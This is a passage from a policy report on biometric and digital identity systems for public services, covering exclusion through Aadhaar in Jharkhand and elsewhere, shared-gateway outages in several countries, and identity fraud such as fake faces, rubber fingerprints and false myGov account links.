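Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the whole average effect to losses among unlinked households. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since 23% of households were unlinked and a 10-point effect on them would produce a 2.3-point average effect. But the researchers also estimate that linked households became 2.3 points more likely to receive nothing, and that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The study shows that missing links did a lot of damage, but it can't rule out that worn fingerprints also kept some linked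 families from getting food.

The economists found that shops with weak signals, or with machines that had to be online, did no worse than others, although many critics had expected poor mobile coverage to be the main problem.

Unlinked households also risked losing their ration cards over time. Between October 2016 and May 2018 the state deleted 144,161 cards, 6% of the total and three times the proportion it had deleted in the two years before. It removed 36% of unlinked cards and 2% of linked ones. Unlinked cards were more likely to belong to ghost (nonexistent) households, but these were so rare that 88% of the deleted cards belonged to real households. This part of the study is descriptive, and some of those real households may have moved away or lost their eligibility.

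### When the state began to count the grain

The larger losses came in July 2017, when Jharkhand started using the machines' records to control stock. Until then, the state had sent each shop enough grain for all its customers every month, regardless of how much the shop had handed out before. Under the new system, called reconciliation, it subtracted the grain that the records implied the dealer should still have.

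In the economists' example, a dealer gives customers 85% of his grain each month but still receives full deliveries. After eight months, he should have 120% of a month's supply in stock according to the records, so the state sends him nothing in order to recover the surplus. If he has been stealing the surplus and selling it as it arrived, he has no grain left and his customers go without food from his shop that month.

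By July, shops in the first wave had eleven months of records and shops in the second wave had two. Chance decided which shops had the longer record, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the rule.

| In July 2017, the first month | Machines for eleven months | Machines for two months |
|---|---|---|
| Grain the state believed each shop still held, on average | 7,715 kg | 3,346 kg |
| Fall in the value the state sent out, per card | Rs 182 (37%) | Rs 92 (19%) |
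| Part of that fall borne by households | Rs 62 | Rs 20 |
| Rise in the share of people receiving nothing | 13 points | 4.3 points |

Leakage did fall. Two-thirds of the cut in the areas with longer records, and more than three-quarters in the others, was grain that would not have reached households anyway. But even in the areas with shorter records, households bore 22% of the cut. The economists estimate that the new rule left 1.2 million to 1.7 million more people without food that month, depending on when they assume districts outside the experiment got their machines. Dealers and customers hated the policy, and the state suspended it after four months, then brought it back the following year.

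Households also used their fingerprints to confirm purchases of more grain than they received. Each month's delivery now depended on the sales recorded the month before, so both customers and dealers had a reason to overstate sales. The fingerprint confirmed that the right person had come to the shop, but not whether she had received five kilos per person or only four.

Another 300,000 people lost food when the machines arrived, bringing the total who lost access at some point to between 1.5 million and 2 million, or 10 to 13% of the people the study represents. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) give the same total in the version published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* and keep the conclusion that the harm "appear[s] to have been driven primarily" by the way the state managed the transition.

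### Andhra Pradesh, and how far management explains the harm

The same three economists had earlier studied a similar technology in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, where the state issued biometric smartcards for cash payments in rural welfare programmes. Leakage fell, and beneficiaries were better off in every respect the economists measured. In their surveys, 93% of people viewed the smartcards favourably, compared with 44% for Jharkhand's reform.

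Andhra Pradesh introduced biometric payment cards over several years. Two years after the launch, fewer than half of payments were biometrically authenticated, because local agents could still pay people by hand while they waited for a card. Jharkhand moved more than 90% of households onto biometric machines in about six months and did not let dealers override them. Andhra Pradesh also passed the recovered money on to beneficiaries, while Jharkhand wanted to save money in its budget.

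The comparison is suggestive but inconclusive because the two states differ in too many ways. Andhra Pradesh's programme paid cash, while Jharkhand's sold grain. Much of the fraud in Andhra Pradesh involved recipients who did not exist or households that had done no work for the public jobs scheme, and fingerprint checks are good at stopping both. Nonexistent recipients were rare in Jharkhand, so there was little such fraud to prevent. Nobody randomised the override, which might be the most important feature.

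The evidence from inside Jharkhand is stronger. Customers lost more at shops with longer records of undistributed stock, and the length of the record was randomly assigned. The economists estimate that households would have lost nothing if the state had forgiven old shortfalls and counted stock only from July. This is a projection to shops with no recorded surplus, although 15% of shops came close, with less than a tenth of a month's supply on their books.

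Even if the exclusions in Jharkhand came from a badly managed transition, that is reassuring only if governments manage transitions well, and Jharkhand ranked 17th of 19 large states on an index of governance. Over 99% of the state's ration cards had a linked Aadhaar number by May 2018, which should have ended that problem. But Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication of 800M ration beneficiaries underway* reported that by July 2025 the central government was pushing the states through another verification drive, this time of all 800 million ration beneficiaries. Such a drive checks each person rather than each card, so a grandson whose fingerprint scans well can still collect the family's rice but cannot verify his grandmother.

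### The government's case

The fraud is real, and India's government has a decent argument that identity checks help to reduce it. The parliamentary committee noted that officials had removed 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025. It also reported 29.1 million suspect beneficiaries still on the rolls, including 3 million duplicates, 3.4 million dead people and 560,000 people listed as over 100 years old. The law caps the number of beneficiaries at 813.5 million, so a dead person's entry can take a place that a poor family needs. The committee found that 7.9 million more people could be added under the cap and asked for drives to find eligible households that had been left out.

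Muralidharan and colleagues also describe a study of fuel subsidies in which government spending fell substantially once the money went to Aadhaar-linked bank accounts. Without a household survey, its author could not rule out that some genuine customers had dropped out. Muralidharan and colleagues cite surveys in which people who missed their rations blamed causes unrelated to Aadhaar more often than Aadhaar. In Jharkhand, 15% of households were getting no rations each month before the machines were introduced, so critics who compare the new system with an old one that worked are making the wrong comparison.

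The government's figures cannot measure fraud. Of the 29.1 million suspect beneficiaries, about 22 million are on the list because their ration cards are inactive. A card can become inactive because its holder died, moved to another city or never existed, but also because the holder gave up after six months of failed fingerprint checks. In Jharkhand, 88% of deleted cards belonged to real households. If a tenth of the 68 million cards removed nationwide also belonged to real households, 6.8 million households lost their cards. Nobody knows the true share, but a survey of a few thousand deleted cards would give a fair idea of it.

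The official success rates have a similar gap. IMPRI's *SARTHAK-PDS (2026)*, a brief from an Indian research institute, reports that more than 98% of foodgrain transactions are authenticated. But a visit counts as a transaction only if the person receives grain, so Aadhilakshmi, who left with no rice, does not lower that percentage. According to the committee, 99.3% of beneficiaries now have a linked Aadhaar number, which leaves about 5.6 million people unlinked.

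Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that a call centre could cheaply detect exclusion by phoning a random sample of beneficiaries every month to ask whether they got their food. They also propose checking the beneficiary list periodically instead of checking fingerprints at every purchase. This would remove dead people and duplicate entries, and a labourer with worn fingerprints would risk failing a check once every few years instead of twelve times a year. However, periodic checks would not stop a dealer from recording sales to people who never came, and they would make it harder to let people collect their rations from any shop in the country.

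### Uganda: people who never got a card

India had issued Aadhaar numbers to 91% of its people by June 2019. Where enrolment is less complete, people can lose access to services without ever going through an identity match.

Uganda launched its national digital identity system, Ndaga Muntu, in 2014, with fingerprints and facial photographs in a central database. The Registration of Persons Act of 2015 required institutions that provide public services to ask for the card or its number, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights gateway or gatekeeper*. This made the card a common legal requirement across public services, whether or not a given clinic could check fingerprints.

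*Chased Away and Left to Die* (2021) documents failures in Uganda's national ID system. It draws on seven months of research by the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University and two Ugandan organisations, the Initiative for Social and Economic Rights and Unwanted Witness. Some of the failures happened at enrolment. Scanners could not read the fingerprints of old people who had worked with their hands all their lives, and officials told one woman that the system could not capture her picture because of her grey hair.

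The Senior Citizens' Grant pays cash to Ugandans over 80. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, at least 50,000 of about 200,000 eligible people could not get it. That is one in four, a far higher rate of exclusion than any biometric matcher in normal use would produce. For many eligible people, the grant is their only income. Some may have missed out because registration offices were far away or officials recorded their age or name wrongly, rather than because of biometric failure.

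Uganda's public health centres began to require the national ID in 2019. Before then, the country had no single, rigid ID rule for patients. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice reports that health workers have since chased away women without a card, some of them pregnant. In March 2021 the government announced that it would also require the card for Covid-19 vaccines, and two of the organisations behind the research sued.

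A nurse who sends a pregnant woman home because she has no ID card is applying a rule without using AI. The problem began at enrolment. Enrolment failures are worse than authentication failures in one respect, because a person without an ID number is refused everywhere until someone enrols them, whereas a person whose fingerprint scan fails may succeed the next day with cleaner hands. Chakraborty and colleagues' claim that exclusion has moved from enrolment to authentication may well hold for India, where enrolment is nearly universal, but it does not hold for Uganda.

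### The United States: questions about a life on paper

Many Americans who apply for benefits online have to prove their identity remotely. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Remote Identity Proofing* explains that one common method uses questions instead of a face check. Applicants are asked about past addresses, cars they bought or former employers, which a thief with a stolen wallet should not know. The centre, a Washington research institute that works on programmes for poor people, argues that applicants need better options.

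These questions work for people with extensive records. If someone has never bought a car, has worked mostly for cash and has lived with relatives, the system has little to ask her about, and she may be the kind of person the benefit is for. She fails much as if she had not enrolled, even though no agency ever asked her to enrol. Biometric checks are the main alternative. In the government test described in the previous section, the best of five such products refused about one genuine person in ten. An agency that replaces the questions with a face check will therefore help people with thin records but turn away some people who used to pass.

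### Faces in place of fingerprints

India has responded to the problem of worn fingerprints by adding face checks. Pensioners must prove once a year that they are still alive, and those whose fingerprints do not scan can use a face check instead. Ration shops have begun to use face checks too. In July 2026 the parliamentary committee asked the food department to provide reliable alternatives to fingerprints.

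Face checks should help many people who fail fingerprint checks, such as bricklayers with no usable fingerprints, and a phone camera costs less to provide than a new scanner. But some people who fail one check are likely to have trouble with the other. The oldest pensioners have the most worn fingers and the most changed faces, and their enrolment photographs may date from soon after Aadhaar began in 2009. People with acid burns have more trouble with a face check than a fingerprint check, and blind people may need help to use a face check.

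A report on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site describes an elderly woman called Devi trying to complete her yearly proof of life. Her fingers are too bent with age for the scanner, and she cannot receive a one-time code because she has no mobile phone linked to her Aadhaar record. The remaining option was a face check, which kept failing indoors. Her grandson Pooran carried her outside on his shoulder. An activist, Nikesh Kumar, tried again in the bright sun, and the check succeeded.

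In tests by Howard and colleagues, liveness checks refused far more people in near darkness, which may explain why the check worked in the courtyard. But besides better light, Devi needed a grandson strong enough to carry her and an activist who thought of trying again outside. An old woman who lives alone may have neither.

Critics have also objected to face checks for benefits at Anganwadi centres, which provide food locally to young children and their mothers. Children's faces are hard to match. In NIST's border tests, algorithms did worst on people whose first photograph dated from their early teens, and a toddler's face changes faster than a teenager's. Checking the mother's face instead avoids this problem, but the child's food then depends on whether her mother can come to the centre in person on a day when the camera and the network both work.

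## Outages and supplier failures that stop many services at once

A face check at an Anganwadi centre needs a camera, a network connection, a matcher and a central database. If any one of them is down, the mother may go home without her child's food. Engineers say that such parts are in series, because the chain works only while every part works. The availability of a part is the share of time for which it works. If the parts fail independently, the availability of the whole chain is the product of theirs:

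A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

A gateway with an availability of 99.9% is down for about 8.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year. But suppose Ruth's rent claim needs five parts to work: the sign-in, the document check, the face matcher, the record matching and the housing department's own system. If each is available 99.9% of the time, then their combined availability is A = 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995, and there are about 44 hours a year when Ruth cannot claim. Every supplier whose computers have to respond during her visit adds another factor to the product, which can lower the availability but never raise it.

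The formula overstates the lost time when parts share a cause of failure. If the matcher and the database are in the same building, a power cut stops both at the same time, so Ruth loses those hours only once.

The formula also counts a part as working whenever it responds. The gateway's availability could still be 100% on a day when a badly set threshold refused almost everyone, so a high availability figure is poor evidence that entitled people are getting through.

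### Twenty services behind one gateway

Two hypothetical countries have twenty public services each. In the first, every service has its own gateway, which is available 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the others. In the second, all twenty services share one gateway that is also available 99.9% of the time. In both countries, only gateways can fail.

| Hours in a year | Twenty separate gateways | One shared gateway |
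|---|---|---|
| Lost by each service | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Lost by all services, added together | 175 | 175 |
| With at least one service unreachable | 174 | 8.8 |
| With two or more services unreachable | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| With all twenty unreachable | Practically none | 8.8 |

Sharing a gateway doesn't change average downtime, but it makes the outages coincide. In the first country, where services don't share a gateway, at least one service is unreachable for a total of about a week each year, but two are rarely down at once. In the second, where they do, all the services go down together.

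Some people are better off in the second country, where services share a gateway. If a claim needs documents from two services, separate gateways must both be up, and the claimant loses about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours with a shared gateway. But a man who has no money for food and could get help from either of two services is better off with separate gateways. They are down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year, while the shared gateway leaves him with nowhere to apply for 8.8 hours a year.

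Simultaneous failures are also harder for staff to handle. When one service out of twenty goes down, it can borrow clerks and phone lines from the other nineteen. Departments can't do this when all twenty go down, because each needs its own staff. A government whose services share a gateway therefore needs more staff in reserve to give the same help during an outage, even though the gateway is no less reliable than before.

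An availability of 99.9% would mean roughly 500,000 failed sign-ins a year for Login.gov and about 33 million failed authentications for Aadhaar. Most of those people could try again later. The harm depends on how long each outage lasts, which the percentage does not show. A ten-minute outage every week adds up to about the 8.8 hours of downtime a year that 99.9% allows, and hardly anyone would remember it. One six-day outage every 16 years gives about the same average, but six days is a very long time for a family with no savings to wait.

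Real outages tend to be less tidy than this. As far as is publicly known, none of the five incidents below began in an AI model. They are relevant to a gateway that uses AI because its matcher runs on the same computers, in the same buildings and under the same kinds of contract as everything else.

### South Korea: one building, 647 services

On a Friday night in September 2025, a battery exploded during routine maintenance at a government data centre in South Korea and started a fire. The centre belonged to the National Information Resources Management Agency and hosted the government's cloud services. The interior ministry counted 647 affected digital government services that Sunday, according to Biometric Update's *South Korea gradually brings digital government services back online after fire*. Customs, the police and the fire services were among the organisations affected. By 10 p.m.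 on Sunday, engineers had restored 30 of the 647 services.

The mobile identity card was among those 30. The ministry was restoring systems in order of importance, and many public and private services use the card to verify identity. A private company whose own computers were all running that weekend could still have been unable to verify a customer, because the card depended on a building that had just burned. It therefore made sense to repair the card early, although this made no difference to government services whose own servers were still down.

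The single point of failure was the data centre, one level below the identity check. Even if each of the 647 services had had its own login and matcher, South Korea could still have lost them all by keeping them in that building. The number of services that would fail together depends on where their computers are as well as how many logins they use.

The battery's warranty had expired the year before. President Lee Jae Myung apologised and said the government had not put an effective backup in place after a major disruption to its services in 2023. A second failure within three years is hard to blame on bad luck, particularly because the first had shown the need for a backup.

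### Nepal: an ageing system and a licence that was running out

Nepal's agencies check national identity numbers against a central system, the National Identity Management Information System. In the summer of 2026 those checks stopped working. Thirteen agencies had been having trouble since early July, according to Biometric Update's *Nepal’s national ID outage disrupts passports, banking and government services*. By 7 August the number was 16, according to Peoples' Review's *National ID server outage disrupts services at 16 govt agencies* (2026). They included the tax and immigration departments, the land registry, the pension office, the health insurance board, the company registrar and the central bank.

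The passport office was among the worst affected. Applicants who had paid 12,000 rupees for an express passport, which the government guarantees within 24 to 48 hours, waited days or weeks. Some travelled to the office repeatedly or paid to stay longer in Kathmandu. They had filled in the forms correctly and nobody doubted who they were, but the office could not confirm their identity numbers. Banks had the same problem when they tried to update customers' identity records.

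Ram Thapa, the identity department's technology director, blamed a system that had run since 2018 without adequate upgrades and whose processing capacity had dropped sharply. He expected the repair to take another three or four days. Some agencies had by then had trouble for about a month. Similar outages had occurred earlier in the year, with long queues and public protests.

As a fallback, the identity department told the agencies to accept certified confirmation pages on paper, which clerks checked by hand. This kept some services going, but only because the identity system could still produce the pages while it was failing to verify numbers. A fire like South Korea's would probably have stopped both functions.

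The French company IN Groupe, which had supplied the identity system and the matcher that compares fingerprints and faces, sent specialists to Kathmandu to help with the repair. Nepal also depended on the company for a licence that limited how many records the matcher could hold, and the licence had room for only a few thousand more. Once such a licence is full, a country cannot enrol new applicants even if the matcher is working properly.

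Thapa blamed the outage on the old system, so the licence appears to be a separate problem, but it did weaken the government's bargaining position. With enrolment about to stop, Nepal had little time to invite other bids. It awarded IN Groupe the contract for a new matcher without the normal tender, as its procurement law allows. The new matcher has a capacity of 10 million records, and Nepal has already collected biometric data from around 20 million people. If 10 million is the total capacity, it is half of what the country needs today. If it is added to existing capacity, it would cover roughly everyone else in a country of about 30 million.

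Meanwhile, on 8 May, Nepal's government had cancelled a global tender for running and maintaining the identity system and decided to manage it in-house, citing digital sovereignty. A country has good reasons not to want a foreign contractor controlling its citizens' access to passports, but officials inside the department told reporters that they lacked the expertise to recover from a major failure. The department still depended on IN Groupe's specialists, and cancelling the tender had left it without a long-term maintenance contract when it needed them.

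The outage does not show whether cancelling the tender was a mistake. According to Thapa, the system had been neglected since 2018, so a contractor appointed in May would have had only weeks to fix the overloaded system. Training local engineers before the takeover would have helped more than either cancelling the tender or awarding it.

The Nepalese government is also making its identity card mandatory for passports, banking, social security, driving licences, property sales and university entrance exams, although it has printed only 7.8 million cards. Each new requirement adds a service that the next outage will stop, even if the identity system does not become less reliable.

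### Britain: the payments that did not need a login

On the night of Thursday 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, detected an intruder trying to get into its systems. The next morning it announced in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026) that it had taken some online services offline as a precaution. On Saturday it confirmed that the attack was deliberate and called it "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems", according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026).

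The department chose to switch the services off. When operators do not know how far an intruder has got, they have to choose between closing systems that may be safe and leaving open one that may not be. Closing systems is certain to cause harm, but it limits further damage. The more services depend on the same systems, the more services operators have to close to be safe.

In *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack*, the charity Citizens Advice listed nine benefits that people might be unable to reach, including the state pension, carers' and disability benefits, and Universal Credit, the main payment for people on low incomes or out of work. The service for reporting a death to several departments at once was also affected. The 8.4 million people on Universal Credit could not open the online journals they use to report changes and receive messages, according to Inquisitr's *DWP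 confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026). But the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) said it would keep making its roughly 2.5 million payments a day.

The department has not published a technical explanation, but the way the benefits work suggests one. Once it has accepted a claim, it holds the claimant's bank details and the amount due, so its computers can send the money on payday without the claimant doing anything. Switching off the online accounts stopped claimants from sending information through them, but the department could still pay people using what it already had. It had also treated paying claimants and collecting their information as separate work before. DWP Digital's *Supporting DWP's critical digital services during the coronavirus outbreak* (2020) listed an expansion of payment capacity and an online identity check for new claimants as different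 projects.

Payments to self-employed people on Universal Credit do depend on a login, because claimants have to report their earnings every month. When they could not do so online, the department asked them to go to a jobcentre, or had a case manager phone them, so that it could work out their payments as usual. The minister Lilian Greenwood described this on 7 December in a written answer, published in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The arrangement relied on staff who could take the figures by hand. In June 2026 another minister, Stephen Timms, had told MPs that people who could not use the website could claim by phone, receive printed letters or get help in a jobcentre, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2026).

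In an Indian ration shop, a six-day Aadhaar failure would leave everyone who came during it without rations, however long they had been on the list. Britain's arrangement does less to catch fraud at each payment, but it can keep paying people when its website is down.

It is less certain that every payment arrived. Some claimants reported missed or late payments, and the government moved 600 civil servants to the phone lines, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services*, a summary of press reports. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told the House of Commons that any missed payments were unrelated to the attack. Steve Darling, an opposition MP, then asked how many payments the department had missed on each day since 26 November. Timms gave no number in his answer of 7 December, also published by UK Parliament, and repeated that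 regular payments were unaffected.

McFadden may well be right. If one payment in a thousand goes wrong in an ordinary week, 2,500 people a day have a genuine complaint unrelated to any attack. Comparing the days after 26 November with the same days in October would test this, and the department presumably has both sets of figures.

New claimants had the hardest time because they had no existing payments for the department to continue. Someone who lost her job on 27 November could still claim by phone, and Citizens Advice told people in her position to try every day and note each attempt. For most benefits, the department could later backdate the claim to the day she first tried, so the outage delayed her money but did not reduce it. Claims for Personal Independence Payment, Disability Living Allowance and Attendance Allowance cannot be backdated, so a disabled person who waited for the website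 to return instead of phoning may have permanently lost the money for those days.

Universal Credit's website returned on 2 December, six days after the attack. Carter (2026), in *Universal Credit Website Back Online*, reported that the department still could not check new claimants' identity documents online, so staff did it by phone or in person at jobcentres. The online check dates from 2020, when the department brought it forward to spare people a visit to a jobcentre during the pandemic. The department could go back to something like the older method because it still had staffed jobcentres. Governments tend to see cutting these as a way to save money once an online gateway is running well.

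Six days is quick compared with other attacks on British public bodies. On New Year's Eve 2024, attackers breached the online portal of the Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers for people who cannot afford them. The agency discovered the breach in April 2025 and shut down many of its digital services from May. Lawyers regained full access only after all of them had moved to a new identity management system, according to Solicitor News' *Legal aid systems restored after cyberattack as ministers push faster reform*. Kensington and Chelsea, a London council, took all its systems offline after an attack in December 2025. The council announced in *Nearly all Council services restored following cyber attack* (2026) that it had restored 94% of them by 1 July 2026 and expected to finish by the end of the summer.

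The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the speed and nature of the activity pointed to an attack "enabled using AI tools", and McFadden told the Commons much the same. Neither explained what the tools did, according to Martin (2026) in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*. Nothing they said suggests that a matcher or an eligibility model in the department went wrong. Faster attacks could still make precautionary shutdowns more common, because operators would have less time to find out which systems are safe.

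The attack hit one department, and the next day the prime minister's office said there was no evidence that the attacker had targeted others. If the operators of GOV.UK One Login had to make the choice the DWP made, people might be unable to sign in to tax, driving and benefit services on the same morning, even if those services' own systems were working. Payments that run without a login would probably continue, as they did in November, but people with a tax return due that night might be unable to file it.

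### When only one route fails

Some failures in a shared gateway stop only some of its users. On 8 July 2026, people had trouble proving their identity to One Login with a passport on its website. The operators posted a status notice, *Important* (2026), at 11:22 and announced that the service was working again at 12:14. The recorded outage was therefore 52 minutes, though the fault must have started somewhat earlier.

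The operators told people to use the One Login app or the separate identity-checking app, which were unaffected, so a person with a smartphone lost a few minutes. People whose identity One Login had already verified could still reuse it. A first-time applicant without a smartphone had neither option and would have had to wait or prove their identity another way.

The notice's text describes the apps and identity reuse as unaffected, but its list of affected components includes mobile app checks and identity reuse. Somebody may have ticked too many boxes, or the fault may have been wider than the operators first thought. Anyone estimating One Login's availability from its status page would get a different answer depending on which part of the notice they believed.

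Login.gov had a longer failure of the same kind. On 19 March 2026 it announced that nobody could prove their identity with a passport because of problems at one of the outside companies that check documents for it. Everything else was working normally. Pingoru, which relays other services' status notices, lists the incident as lasting 14 hours and 4 minutes in *Partial outage for Identity Verification using passports* (2026). It was mostly overnight on the American east coast, from just before 7 p.m. until almost 9 a.m.

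The 14-hour outage exceeded the 8.8 hours of downtime that 99.9% availability allows in a whole year, so the passport route missed that standard in a single night. Sign-in was unaffected, and Login.gov's overall availability for the same period might still look excellent. The supplier was a single point of failure only for people without a verified account who wanted to use a passport. People who already had an account, or who could show a driving licence instead, did not depend on the supplier that night.

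An applicant sees one government website and cannot easily find out in advance which companies it depends on. An agency that offers a second gateway as a backup may be buying both from the same company, so the two may not be independent. The operators can find out because they sign the contracts. They can ask, for each supplier, how many people would have no other way to reach services if it suddenly stopped working.

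As more agencies adopt Login.gov under the White House order, a fault like the one in March could delay first-time applicants at many more of them by the summer of 2028. The March fault stayed small because Login.gov's staff could stop accepting passports, leave the rest running, and accept passports again when the supplier recovered. The DWP's staff may not have been able to close just one route, because they had an intruder in their systems and weren't certain where he had been.

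## Attacks on authentication and what they open

An impostor who passes an identity check causes no outage. If one signs in as Ruth, the gateway records a successful sign-in and the departments behind it treat the impostor as her. Ruth may not learn of it until months later, when she asks about her tax refund and is told that it went to a stranger's bank account. Victims find out late and operators may never find out, so counts of these failures are incomplete. Most of what the public knows comes from police operations, watchdogs' reports and the fraud that tax offices detected.

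### Five classes of attack

In a presentation attack, somebody shows the sensor a copy, such as a photograph, a mask or a moulded fingerprint. The sensor works normally and accurately records the copy.

An injection attack bypasses the sensor by feeding altered or generated pictures into the data stream between the device and the software that judges them. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's standard for online identity, warns that every kind of remote identity proofing is open to this in some way, including a video call with a trained employee. Comparing faces does not prevent it, because a matcher only measures how alike two faces are, and a good forgery of a person's face should score well.

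A cloned voice is the equivalent for phone lines that recognise callers by their speech.

A thief can sign in to Ruth's account with her own password, which he may have bought or tricked her into giving him, without faking anyone's physical features. He can also open a new account in her name and get a department to connect her file to it. Ruth's password can't prevent this, however strong it is, because the false link doesn't involve it.

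Generative AI makes fake faces and voices easier to make, but attackers can use a stolen password or a phishing link without AI. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* offers no separate controls for AI and treats it as a tool attackers can use to commit or scale up older kinds of fraud.

### What one impersonation is worth

Suppose a thief gets past a gateway with probability p. Behind it are n services, and service i then lets him take something worth vᵢ with probability qᵢ. On average, each attempt earns him:

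p × (q₁v₁ + q₂v₂ + … + qₙvₙ)

If a department accepts the gateway's authentication without further checks, its q is 1. If every department does so, the thief's reward is p times the total value of everything behind the gateway.

Suppose ten services are each worth $400 to a thief, and an attempt costs him $600 and works one time in five. Against a department with its own check, an attempt brings in $80 on average, so he loses money. If all ten share one gateway and check nothing more, an attempt brings in $800 on average and he makes a profit, although the check is as hard to beat as before. If the departments add a second check before anyone can change bank details, and it stops three-quarters of thieves, the average falls to $200 and the attack loses money again.

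The full sum is an upper limit, because a thief gains little from Ruth's licence renewal and can divert her pension only if she draws one.

Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), in the authentication volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines*, recommend comparing a face or fingerprint on the user's own device, because a central verifier exposes more people to a single attack. A passkey works this way. The phone checks its owner's face, so a thief who fools that phone can impersonate only its owner.

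### Australia: real tax files, false accounts

In Australia, one myGov account gives access to Centrelink (welfare payments), Medicare (public health insurance), Child Support, the tax office and other services. Criminals used identity details stolen in large data breaches, including those at the telecoms company Optus and the health insurer Medibank, to open bogus myGov accounts and link them to real taxpayers' files.

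Fraud against the Australian Taxation Office affected more than 15,000 people over two financial years, according to iTnews' *ATO attackers filed $557 million in false claims*. The office disclosed the figures after a freedom of information request. It cancelled over 37,000 tax returns and business activity statements worth A$557.8 million, or about A$37,000 per victim. It caught some of the claims before paying them, so the actual loss was smaller.

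A false link could also give access to services other than tax. SBS's *Revealed* reported that fraudsters used links to Medicare and Centrelink accounts to make bogus tax claims and to claim support payments.

Record matching failed here, not a matcher or the myGov sign-in, since the criminals signed in to accounts they had opened themselves. Each department decides what a person must show to prove that a file is theirs. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that these standards varied and that this "presents shared risk for myGov participants". According to its report, *Keeping myGov Secure*, the departments hold nearly all the personal information and myGov holds very little. A thief who opens one file may therefore find details that another department asks about.

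Criminals who got into a genuine myGov account could generally change personal details or bank accounts, or link more services, without further checks, according to iTnews' *Services Australia's sweeping security uplift plans for myGov*. The value of q in the formula above was therefore close to 1.

I think the Australian system shared the wrong part. People reached every service through one account, but the services had no common proof of identity. If every new link to a service had required the same strong proof, a criminal with a stolen name and birth date would have had a much harder job.

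Services Australia, which runs myGov, says in *Keeping people's information secure* that it has added controls on changes to bank details, a second sign-in step for changes to account settings, and stronger checks when people link Centrelink, Medicare or Child Support. It had completed three of the Ombudsman's four recommendations. The Hawkesbury Gazette's *myGov security improves, but checks over phone and in person still need improvement* (2026) reported on 2 December that the fourth was still open because the agency had yet to show that it protects sensitive changes equally well online, by phone and at a counter.

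Other departments have to strengthen their own links. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) changed its linking process in June 2026 because fraud was still rising, according to *ATO updates myGov linking process to combat fraud* (Tse, 2026). Two years earlier, the tax watchdog, IGTO, had argued in *Combatting tax fraud* that the ATO needed to make sure refunds go to the right bank account. The ATO (2024) agreed in principle with most of the watchdog's recommendations. Checking the bank account seems a good place to start, because it stops a thief from collecting the money whichever way he got in.

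### Brazil: other people's faces

In Brazil, criminals used manipulated faces to pass the face check on gov.br, the national gateway, and got into about 3,000 accounts, according to *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil* (Souza Júnior, 2025), a newspaper commentary on the Federal Police operation against them. The security company Brownpipe says the operation took place on 13 May and involved five arrest warrants and 16 search warrants.

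Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2025) reported that a gang used altered videos, AI-edited images and realistic masks to seek the benefits attached to Gov.br accounts. Some of the faces belonged to dead people. Gov.br gives access to thousands of digital public services.

A liveness test based on facial movement can accept a faked face of a dead man, since the faked faces could blink, smile and turn. It can also reject a living person who cannot make those movements, such as Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor who could not blink and whose bank in India turned her away.

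A check against death records would have caught the use of the dead man's identity, however good the mask was. NIST requires this check for all identity proofing under its guidelines. It would not protect living victims, and mistakes in the records would lock out some living people, so the records need a quick way to correct errors.

Souza Júnior, a cybersecurity consultant, argues that the damage to the credibility of Brazil's digital identity was worse than the diverted benefits. He may be right, but 3,000 people also had to convince the government that someone else had been using their faces.

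### India: copied fingerprints

Millions of Indians, many of them in villages, withdraw cash through the Aadhaar-enabled Payment System. The customer gives a local agent an Aadhaar number and a fingerprint, and the money comes out of the linked bank account. The home ministry told a parliamentary committee that fraudsters were using "dummy fingers or rubber fingers" to make withdrawals, according to Biometric Update's *India envisages additional measures against growing Aadhaar-enabled payments fraud*.

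Aadhaar-enabled payments accounted for 11% of cyber financial fraud in 2023, according to a home ministry study reported in Scroll's *11% of cyber financial frauds done through Aadhaar-enabled payment in 2023* (2024). The national helpline received 1.31 million complaints about such fraud that year. If the 11% applies to complaints, about 144,000 concerned Aadhaar payments. The system handled more than 200 million transactions in April 2023. At that pace, there was roughly one complaint for every 17,000 transactions. Some of these complaints may not involve copied fingerprints.

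Banks' own figures look far smaller. Union Bank of India reported Rs 243 billion of Aadhaar-based transactions in 2022 and customer losses of only Rs 781,000, about Rs 3 in every million, according to figures given to Parliament and published by ETV Bharat. HDFC Bank's customers lost Rs 737,000 on Rs 17 billion, a rate thirteen times as high. Even at Rs 1,000 each, the losses in the 144,000 complaints would have totaled Rs 144 million. The figures cover different years, but the growth in fraud seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. More likely, many customers complained to the helpline about losses that their banks did not record as fraud.

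A copied fingerprint is worse than a stolen card because a finger can't be replaced. Temoshok and colleagues give this as a reason to limit biometrics in authentication, and they allow biometrics only alongside a physical device that the user holds. Fingerprints and faces are not secret either, because people leave fingerprints on whatever they touch and publish their faces online, and methods for cancelling a compromised biometric are not widely available. Indian villagers who pay by fingerprint need no phone or card. The system therefore suits people who have neither, but a copied fingerprint can be enough to steal from them.

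The same national system checks fingerprints at ration shops. If its operators made the scanners stricter everywhere to stop people using rubber fingers at bank agents, more labourers with worn fingerprints would probably be refused rice. The central bank is looking for other safeguards and published a discussion paper on them in April 2026, according to TaxGuru's summary of a government reply to Parliament.

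### Australia: a journalist's own voice

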